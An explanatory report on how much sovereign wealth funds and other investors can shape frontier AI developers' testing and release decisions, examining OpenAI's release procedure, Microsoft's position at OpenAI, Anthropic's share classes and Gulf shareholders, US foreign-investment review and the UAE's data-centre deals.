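# Can a state that invests in frontier AI developers shape their safety and release decisions?

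## What a stake gives its owner, and who decides on a release

Governments have become part-owners of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore hold shares in Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Norway's oil fund holds shares in listed technology groups and votes at their meetings. In China, state bodies hold 1% stakes in some companies, and these stakes carry special powers. In the United States, several plans from 2026 would give the public a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and in its rivals.

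A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Its release decisions are whether to make a model available, limit who may use it, delay it or withdraw it. A stake is ownership of part of a company, with or without a vote. States buy stakes for reasons such as returns and access to technology, but some advocates of public ownership also hope for a say in how developers test their models and protect them from theft, and in when they release them. A state's influence over these decisions depends less on the size of its stake than on who inside the developer makes them and what the shares or the contract allow an owner to demand of that person.

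### From test results to a release

The large developers publish safety frameworks, their own rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), four parties handle a release: the staff who test the model, an internal advisory group, the chief executive and the board.

The staff begin with automated tests in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to speed up AI research itself. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release,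 and a Critical one needs them even during development. The staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, which protections are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose different conditions, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release, may accept the remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. The chief executive or that person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a decision or order a different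 course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

For example, after further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Checks also start before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers containment in closed computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse once outsiders can use it.

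The rules leave room for judgement, and OpenAI can change them. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that doing so does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stays more protective than that developer. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 statement of how it meets Californian and European law, rules out deployment when the remaining risk is too high, but refers readers to the 2025 procedure for who decides.

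Investors have no role in that procedure. An owner who wants to hold back or speed up a model's release has to influence the chief executive, the directors who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, or the company itself through a contract or its need for money.

### What an investor can and cannot compel

A shareholder's greatest power is voting for directors. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can replace the board, and a new board can replace the chief executive. But shareholders cannot order directors to release or withhold a model, because directors owe their duties to the company and must use their own judgement. A shareholder with a 3% stake cannot elect a director without allies. Voting power is also not always proportional to investment. Anthropic divides its shares into classes with different powers over the board, and at OpenAI a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.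 A passive investor, meaning one that has given up or never had a say in the company's decisions, can own a large stake and have no vote.

A board seat gives an investor's nominee one vote among several, access to board papers and the chance to ask difficult questions before a launch. The nominee can press for a review but needs a majority to get one, and owes the company the same duties as every other director. A board observer can attend meetings and read the papers but cannot vote, and the board can usually ask the observer to leave during sensitive items.

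Information rights are contractual rights to receive company information that the public does not get. In most investment contracts, they cover accounts, budgets and forecasts, so an investor would receive safety test results only if the contract named them or included a broader category that covered them. The rights only let an investor compel the company to deliver the information. Their benefit is that an investor can learn of a planned launch in time to object. Giving such rights to a foreign state is awkward, because a report on a model's dangerous capabilities is itself worth protecting from foreign states.

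On paper, a contractual veto is the strongest instrument for a small holder. The company promises not to take certain steps without the investor's consent, and the promise binds it whether the investor owns 30% or 1%. But the contract has to list those steps. The usual lists cover a sale of the company, new classes of shares, changes to its founding documents and large debts. They seldom include product releases, which are ordinary business. A veto holder can block a listed step but cannot order a test or a safeguard, except by trading consent for one. Governments use a version called a golden share, a special share, often of little or no economic value, that lets them veto listed decisions or appoint a director. If the listed decisions are only moving the head office and closing a factory, the government has no veto over the release of an AI model.

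Informal access, meaning calls, dinners and text messages with executives, may be the route that investors use most, although it gives them no power to compel a decision. An executive who expects to need the investor's money, data centres or political goodwill has reason to listen. These contacts leave little trace, so outsiders tend to learn of them only when a court orders people to hand over their messages.

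A state investor can still threaten to withhold money from the next funding round. This could matter because frontier developers need enormous sums, but how much it matters depends on who else would buy the shares. Suppose a developer wants to sell $10 billion of new shares, and a state fund offers to buy $2 billion of them if the developer delays a model by three months.

| Billions of dollars (invented) | Just enough buyers | More buyers than shares |
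|---|---|---|
| Shares for sale | 10 | 10 |
| All offers, including the fund's | 10 | 25 |
| Offers left if the fund walks away | 8 | 23 |
| Money the developer fails to raise | 2 | 0 |

If the fund withdraws from the left-hand round, the developer loses a fifth of the round's money, so it has to take the fund seriously. In the right-hand round it loses nothing, because other buyers take up the fund's portion. The developer loses money only if the withdrawn offers exceed the surplus of offers over shares, which here is $15 billion. The fund would need allies with more than $13 billion of offers between them, all willing to withdraw over the same model.

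A withdrawal might still lower the price. Suppose the fund's participation would have helped to keep the company's valuation before the new money at $500 billion, but the remaining buyers value it at $490 billion. The existing owners then give up 2.00% of the company for their $10 billion instead of 1.96%, a difference worth about $200 million. A developer that expects a three-month delay to cost more than that will let the fund withdraw, and the fund will miss out on shares it wanted. The threat becomes effective again when markets fall, when the developer has already budgeted for the fund's later instalments, or when the investor brings something that other buyers cannot, such as compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

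### A test of leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a developer decide differently from how it would otherwise have decided. Owning shares is no proof of it, and neither is a meeting with the chief executive. Four questions sort the cases:

1. Which right did the state hold?
2. Did it use that right?
3. What changed in the developer's tests, security or release decisions?
4. Does something else explain the change?

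Claims of influence most often fail on the question of whether the change would have happened anyway. OpenAI tightened Astra's safeguards in September 2026, as its own framework required after the test results. A shareholder who had asked for this in August could still have claimed a success. Laws, regulators, large customers, bad publicity and staff can each lead to a change that an investor then takes credit for.

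A veto can affect decisions even if its holder never uses it, because executives may drop a plan they expect to be refused. Showing that this happened takes evidence, such as drafts, testimony or the timing of a plan's withdrawal, since otherwise every unused right would count as influence.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft is a company, not a state, but few state investors could hope for as strong a position as it built at OpenAI. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's investments as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% after the change, worth about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without dilution from the latest funding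 rounds. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* still gave 27% in April 2026.

None of this got Microsoft a warning in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who as chief executive had the final word on releases. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that nobody had told him in advance. Someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, Windows Central reported. He then could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly, according to Courthouse News. Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* that he signalled a larger role in OpenAI's governance but left open whether Microsoft would ask for directors of its own. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it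 gave up in July 2024.

Microsoft's power to act in those days had little to do with its shares. The American Bazaar reported from the trial that within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had a plan to take OpenAI's leading executives and much of its staff into a new organisation of its own. Altman was back within days. By the four questions, Microsoft held no shareholder's right over the dismissal and so used none, yet the outcome it wanted came about. A strong rival explanation is that most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, and Nadella himself feared a mass departure. The two causes are hard to separate because a waiting job at Microsoft made the employees' threat easy to carry out. A fund that owns shares but has no AI laboratory or data centres could not have made that offer.

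Microsoft did not use its influence to push for restraint, either. According to Parameter, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and board member, testified that he had told the board in 2023 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to developing safe AI. Microsoft wanted continuity for its customers and its investment.

The trial also revealed Microsoft's informal access to OpenAI. GeekWire reported on messages in which Microsoft executives and Altman discussed possible OpenAI directors in the days after his dismissal. Nadella endorsed one of Altman's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. This is a kind of influence over the board, which can reverse a release decision. But since Altman had proposed her, it is unclear from the messages whether Nadella's approval changed the result.

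One arrangement gave an investor a direct role in releases. In a 2023 account of its safety practices, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI, under procedures dating from 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board reviewed any model that crossed one before its first release or its use in a further product. It had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. These reviews don't establish whether Microsoft's members ever changed OpenAI's mind about a date or a safeguard. Microsoft also later turned out to have bypassed the board, according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam, which was retelling an investigation by the *New Yorker*. It tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. An OpenAI director learned of the test informally, after a board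 meeting. Microsoft at first denied that it had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it. This account is second-hand, as is The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, an agency summary of another newspaper's reporting, but in both Microsoft wanted to move faster than OpenAI advised.

Microsoft could rush a release because it held a licence as well as shares. A licensee that puts a developer's model into its own products makes its own release decisions, and it has to follow the developer's precautions only if the contract requires it to.

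The contract has since changed considerably. At the start of 2025, Microsoft had rights to use OpenAI's models in its products, and OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software calls the models, ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2025). The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. It also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. This clause is the clearest sign of an investor's contract affecting a release, because it implies that OpenAI had needed permission. The restriction cannot have been total, because OpenAI had already published two open-weight models that August. It was probably meant to protect Microsoft's commercial interests, since an exclusive licence loses value once anyone can download a comparable model for free.

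Another clause concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the companies defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Under the October terms, Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end with AGI. A large sum for Microsoft therefore depended on a judgement about how capable OpenAI's models had become.

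The two companies removed that link in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell through any cloud. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites a person familiar with the deal who put the share at 20%, and describes Microsoft as OpenAI's largest shareholder. OpenAI also said that it was winding down the transfer of frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products, which leaves Microsoft with less insight into OpenAI's work.

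One of the April terms still affects releases by requiring OpenAI's products to ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. This determines where a product appears first and could delay it if Azure were slow to get ready. It gives Microsoft no say over whether a model is safe enough to ship. The rest of the package (the shares, the revenue and the licence) gives Microsoft no say in whether OpenAI releases a model either. After seven years and more than $13 billion, Microsoft had gained one joint safety review, which it reportedly bypassed, and some control over sales channels.

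### Exposure

An owner that has the power to restrain a developer may not want to use it. An investing state's exposure is what it loses if the developer slows down, is fined or falls in value, and commercial owners are exposed in the same way. Microsoft's exposure is large. Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft's revenue from its dealings with OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, with another $6 billion owed at the year's end. By October, TecStudio's *Microsoft revela receita de US$ 10 bilhões com OpenAI em um trimestre* (2026) put the amount for a single quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

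Suppose that OpenAI holds back a model that would have brought in a hypothetical $1 billion a month. Over three months, Microsoft would lose $600 million from a 20% revenue share, provided that payments had not yet reached the cap. If investors responded by cutting OpenAI's valuation by $20 billion, a 27% stake would lose another $5.4 billion on paper. The benefit of the delay, such as preventing a wave of cyberattacks, would go almost entirely to people who own no OpenAI shares.

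Owners also lose money when a reckless release ends in lawsuits, fines or a ban, and a patient owner may care about this more than a trader would. But a shareholder can lose no more than the value of its shares, however much damage the model does to everyone else. For harms of the size that safety frameworks deal with, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the owner's loss can be far smaller than the public's.

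A state has a reason for caution that a company like Microsoft lacks, because some of those victims would be its own citizens and its budget would pay for part of the damage. This reason is weaker for a small foreign state whose fund owns part of an American developer, since most of the harm might fall elsewhere while the gains go to its treasury. It is stronger for the developer's home government, but that government also writes and enforces the rules. Once it owns shares, every fine it imposes and every launch it delays takes money from its own portfolio.

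## Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore as shareholders in Anthropic

Abu Dhabi became a large shareholder in Anthropic through the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX had paid $500 million for a stake of about 8%, and early in 2024 its administrators set out to sell the shares to repay its creditors. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabian money, and its executives cited national security, according to CNBC's anonymous sources, as relayed in The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake*.

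The objection did not extend to Abu Dhabi. In March 2024 the FTX estate agreed to sell most of its Anthropic shares to two dozen institutions for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, wholly owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, according to court filings cited in CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). ATIC bought 16,664,167 shares for roughly $500 million, more than half of the sale. CNBC reported that the shares carried no votes. The money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic, so the company owed Abu Dhabi no favours.

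### The memo of July 2025

A year later, in July 2025, WIRED published a Slack message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would itself seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, described the dilemma as one of potentially funding dictators, and Amodei had conceded as much to his staff.

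He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and argued that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He had argued that no American developer should take the money, but once others were taking it, he saw no inconsistency in reluctantly taking it too. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

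In the memo, Amodei distinguished between shares and infrastructure. He opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because an authoritarian government with advanced chips on its soil could use them for military power or to put pressure on democracies. He wanted to limit investment to purely financial stakes, which would give the same government only profits.

He also wrote that an investor who is expected to join future rounds gains some soft power, which makes its later requests harder to refuse, and that Anthropic might not be able to raise the very largest sums without concessions. He proposed to find out how much it could raise without any, which he guessed was still many billions, and to refuse investors who asked for them. Anthropic can do this without losing much funding only while other investors want the shares.

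### Three funding rounds and a listing

Anthropic had many other buyers for its shares. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, joined the September 2025 round alongside Fidelity, BlackRock's funds and a Canadian pension plan, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. Anthropic had first sought $5 billion but raised $13 billion. GIC and Coatue, an American investment firm, led the next round in February 2026, and MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, co-led it, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* (2026).

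| Date | Event | Raised, $ billion | Valuation, $ billion | State investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | 0.9 (to FTX's creditors) | – | Mubadala |
| September 2025 | Series F round | 13 | 183 | QIA, GIC |
| February 2026 | Series G round | 30 | 380 | GIC, MGX |
| May 2026 | Series H round | 65 | 965 | GIC, MGX |
| November 2026 | Listing on Nasdaq | 81.3 | 1,500 | MGX bought more |

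Anthropic's shares, priced at $83, began trading on November 19, 2026 and closed at $97.17. At that price MGX had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion, a spokesperson told The National. The newspaper's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) also lists the Abu Dhabi Investment Council among the major backers. GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion, and its stake was worth about $15 billion at the offer price, according to a Bloomberg figure that Chong repeated in *‘IPO and beyond’*.

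MGX is close to the Emirati government. Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 launched it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser (Semafor, *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026). He is therefore in a position to direct how MGX uses any rights that come with its shares.

MGX's 2026 purchases cannot explain the whole $20 billion gain. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that, before the February round, MGX was in talks to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's insiders sold shares at $25.90 in April, and even $900 million invested at that price would have gained only about $2.5 billion by the November close. Buyers in May and November paid much more per share and gained proportionately less. Most of the profit therefore probably comes from older shares.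 Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* confirms that MGX already held a stake before February but not where it came from. One possible source is the block of shares that Mubadala bought from FTX. One director's holding suggests that Anthropic has since split its shares ten for one, and after such a split the block would have been worth about $16 billion at the November close. If this guess is right, much of Abu Dhabi's gain comes from a purchase that gave Anthropic no money and therefore no reason to feel indebted to Abu Dhabi.

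### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, sets out who would control the listed company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The prospectus divides the common stock into five classes, three of which have no economic value.

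| Class | Holders | Votes on general matters | Say over the board's majority | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, most investors, founders and staff | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1%, from a single share | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes it | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | None | Yes |
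| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None | No |

General matters include electing the directors the Trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide for all of them. Amazon owns 1.92 billion Class N shares, a class that keeps commercial partners out of ordinary votes.

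Anthropic intends its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees elect and can remove a majority of the board, but they do not manage the company or approve models. The directors they elect became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, was appointed, according to an announcement quoted by the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

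A fund that owns 5% of the Class A shares has about 2.5% of the general votes, because Class A shares together carry 49.9% of them. It has no vote in choosing the board's majority. The same calculation applies to the co-founders' personal holdings. Financial Express reported that each co-founder was due to own 3.2% of Class A after the offering and to have 1.6% of the total votes from that stake. If every Class A holder voted against the founders' company, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%.

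No state fund is known to own as much as 5%. American rules require a prospectus to name anyone who owns more than 5% of a voting class, and the only large investors that Anthropic disclosed were Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Two of the funds' stakes can be roughly estimated by assuming that they hold only Class A shares. GIC's $15 billion would buy about 181 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic planned to have about 7.4 billion Class A shares after the offering, based on figures from Financial Express, so GIC would hold about 2.4% of the class and 1.2% of the general votes. MGX would need at least 206 million shares to make a $20 billion gain at $97.17 each, which would give it at least 1.4% of the votes. For Qatar, the only available figure is the 5% upper limit.

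Outside shareholders may once have had another way to affect the board. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a blog that followed developers' safety practices, complained that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms the company had not published. A state fund's shares might then have counted towards the majority needed. Under the new arrangement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the Trust to take over after that. He also doubts that the Trust will do much for safety, because its members seem to him to have been chosen for good governance in general. If he is right, the structure keeps investors away from release decisions but does not guarantee that the people making them will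 be cautious.

### Board seats and information

None of the three states is known to have a director or an observer on Anthropic's board. The directors named in coverage of the prospectus include the two Amodei siblings, Narasimhan and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. None of them represents a state fund.

Information rights are harder to rule out for the years before the listing, because large investors in private companies routinely have them. These rights normally end when a company goes public. Regulation FD, an American securities rule, then bars the company from giving important non-public information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and shareholders who have such information generally cannot trade on it. A test result that might delay a flagship model could well count as important. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to tell MGX little, because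 MGX owns parts of two of Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

GIC has a different kind of access because it also provides services to Anthropic. Chris Emanuel, who heads its technology investments, wrote on the day after the listing that the partnership had "grown well beyond the cheque", as Chong reported. He said GIC had helped with Anthropic's infrastructure needs through an entity called Theseus, introduced its managers to business leaders worldwide and assisted its expansion abroad. GIC had also invested in Ode, a firm that helps companies use Anthropic's technology. These services give GIC's staff regular contact with Anthropic's managers and make the fund somewhat harder to replace than an investor who brings only money. They are all meant to help Anthropic grow faster, and GIC earns more when customers adopt Claude sooner. Emanuel praised Anthropic's emphasis on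 responsible development but did not mention any work by GIC on tests or safeguards.

### The second barrier: American investment law

If a state fund asked for a say in safety and Anthropic was willing to grant it, the fund would still have to deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investment for national security risk. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block or undo it.

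Until 2018 the committee could act only when a foreign investor gained control of an American business. Congress then extended its reach to some minority stakes in companies that handle critical technologies (largely those that need an export licence), critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer with millions of users and government customers probably falls into at least one of these groups. However small the stake in such a company, it comes under the committee's jurisdiction if it gives the foreign investor any of these:

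- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone for either
- access to important technical information that is not public, such as the know-how needed to develop or test a critical technology (financial information does not count)
- a part in substantive decisions about matters such as the use, development or release of critical technologies, other than by voting shares

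These are almost exactly the rights through which an investor could affect a launch. A fund that only votes its Class A shares and reads the accounts has none of them. The rule applies whatever the investor's motive. If Singapore wanted to see the results of Anthropic's biological weapons tests before a release, only to argue for caution, the technical detail in those results could bring GIC's stake under review just as surely as an attempt to copy the model.

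CFIUS approves most of the deals it reviews, but a short filing takes 30 days to assess and a full one can take 90 or more, and Anthropic's rounds have moved faster than that. On February 10, 2026, Bloomberg described a round that would raise more than $20 billion. Three days later The Circuit reported that it had closed at $30 billion. An investor that delayed its part of such a round to negotiate an observer's seat would risk losing its place to one that didn't ask for a seat. The Trump administration has also encouraged investors to forgo such rights. Its America First Investment Policy of February 2025 welcomed passive investment from every country, meaning stakes without governance rights, influence over management or access to non-public technology.

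So the funds have good reason to give up these rights before anyone refuses them. CFIUS filings are confidential by law, so it is unknown whether QIA, GIC or MGX ever made one over Anthropic. The committee's rules also do not cover ordinary persuasion, such as an Emirati official telling Amodei over dinner that he dislikes a policy, because the official gains no rights or secret technical information by doing so.

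### Does the money buy silence?

Critics have concentrated on this informal route. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. A few weeks later Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused the company of a double standard because the paper described Chinese censorship and repression at length but did not mention that Abu Dhabi, which Biddle calls a repressive dictatorship, owned part of Anthropic. The more worrying version of his charge is that a developer which expects more Gulf money will learn to avoid criticising Gulf governments, or to accommodate them in its products, without being asked.

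Anthropic's fullest answer is the 2025 memo, written almost a year before Biddle's article. Amodei expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy and thought the accusation confused taking an investor's money with giving the investor control over the technology. The structure in the prospectus fits that defence, since it gives the funds few votes and no part in choosing the board's majority. But the structure does not answer the point about silence, because Amodei himself had written that the prospect of future investment creates soft power, which works without votes.

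Anthropic's publications since the investments give mixed evidence on whether it has stayed silent about the risks from undemocratic states other than China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei listed undemocratic countries with large data centres as a danger, though a smaller one than China, because their governments could seize the data centres and run advanced models for their own ends. QIA was already a shareholder and MGX was about to enlarge its stake, so the essay is some evidence against silence. The May paper is weaker evidence for it, because a paper about competition with China would naturally focus on China. Biddle's case that Anthropic applies its principles unevenly is stronger than the case that Abu Dhabi caused the unevenness.

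No published document or report shows QIA, GIC, MGX or Mubadala asking Anthropic to run a test, add a safeguard, or delay or speed up a model's release. The closest example is a social media post from May 2026, reported in The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). In it, MGX said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", along with more compute and bigger products. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its answers. MGX could say this without asking Anthropic for anything, and there is no sign that it made its investment conditional on a research budget.

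This absence of evidence is better grounds for ruling out formal rights than informal pressure. A veto, a right to nominate a director or a contract giving a state a say in releases would matter to anyone buying the shares, and Anthropic would have risked lawsuits by leaving it out of the prospectus. If the prospectus discloses none, probably none exists. Informal pressure, such as a phone call, could more easily have gone unnoticed. No lawsuit has yet exposed Anthropic's correspondence with its investors, as Musk's lawsuit exposed Microsoft's with OpenAI. The record is also short, since MGX co-led the February round only nine months before the listing.

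Even a suspicious change in Anthropic's safety or release decisions would be hard to trace to a state. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow development unless the whole industry does. All of its shareholders, including the state funds, might welcome that position. But competition is enough to explain it, since a developer that slowed down alone would expect to lose customers to OpenAI.

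The funds have little financial reason to ask for restraint. Anthropic's shares fell about 8.5% the day after the listing, to roughly $88.90, a paper loss of at least $1.7 billion for MGX. Postponing a model could cause a similar fall. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and xAI would reduce its loss if Anthropic's customers moved to those companies. In theory, an investor in several developers should care less than other owners about which one wins, and might prefer that all of them avoid a reckless race. But MGX also invests in data centres, whose value depends on the industry's growth, so it would lose money if all the developers slowed down together.

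For now, withholding money would not give the funds much influence either. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, by Mowshowitz's count, and it enlarged the share offering in November because so many investors wanted to buy. The listing has weakened the threat further, because a fund that sells its shares on Nasdaq may push the price down but takes no cash out of the company.

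That could change, because Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Its cash and the proceeds of the listing cover about $212 billion, which leaves nearly $590 billion to come from customers, lenders and investors over the coming years. If revenue falls short or markets fall, a state that can invest tens of billions will have fewer competitors and more of the soft power that Amodei described in 2025.

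## The United Arab Emirates' data-centre deals with Microsoft and OpenAI

Abu Dhabi offers developers compute as well as money. A developer that runs its models in a country's data centres depends on that country every day for electricity, permits and protection, whereas it needs a shareholder's goodwill mainly when it sells new shares. The American companies Microsoft and OpenAI have both accepted this kind of dependence in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft bought a stake in the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 in 2024 and is spending billions on data centres in the country. OpenAI has agreed to help run a large computing site that G42 is building.

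### Microsoft's stake in G42

In April 2024, shortly after Abu Dhabi agreed to buy part of Anthropic, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the Emirati company G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX.

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the investment. Despite its name, it is a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, which drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft later wrote that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards in areas such as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are. The customer checks matter because a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced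 chips may try to rent them. G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

G42 made its biggest concession before the deal. American officials worried that China could get advanced American technology through the company. In late 2023 G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and switching to non-Chinese equipment, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Smith was not yet on the board, so his seat cannot have caused this. The prospect of Microsoft's money may have helped, but G42 also needed American chips, which it could get only with the American government's approval. Smith's seat was more useful afterwards, for reassuring Washington that G42 was keeping its word.

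Microsoft gained a director at G42 and a large customer tied to its cloud. Washington, which could already refuse chips, gained a contract that Microsoft would help to enforce. But Abu Dhabi also gained an advocate in Microsoft. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that G42 should eventually get its own export licences, and that it would help if more people in Washington knew what precautions G42 had taken. Earlier that year he had warned the Trump administration that overly strict chip controls could push allies towards Chinese technology.

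Smith had business reasons to say so. By the end of 2025 Microsoft expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion in the UAE, including more than $4.6 billion on data centres, and it planned to spend another $7.9 billion by the end of 2029. A company with that much invested in buildings and equipment loses a lot if relations between the two governments worsen.

The agreement's clause on responsible AI is the only part that might have addressed model safety. In describing it, Microsoft mentions no right for G42 or either government to test or withhold a model. The changes Microsoft does describe, in security, suppliers and customer checks, require G42 to meet American standards and give the UAE no say over an American developer.

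### Stargate UAE

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a much larger project, a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster named after OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States.

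According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), published on the Emirati president's website, the Emirati company G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the network and its security, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner. American companies therefore run the machines at G42's site.

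The Emirati government has a formal role too. According to Gulf Business' *Phase 1 of new UAE-US 5GW AI campus launches in Abu Dhabi*, both governments oversee access to the campus's compute, and only American hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres) and approved cloud providers may use it. Abu Dhabi's funds have no comparable right at Anthropic. If the UAE can refuse a customer, it can affect who runs models on the campus, but the arrangement doesn't show it whether those models are safe.

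The UAE also had to commit to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). If the campus reaches 5 GW, the UAE has to support another 5 GW in America. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs $30 billion, so at the same price the American data centres would cost about $150 billion, though the UAE may lend or raise part of that.

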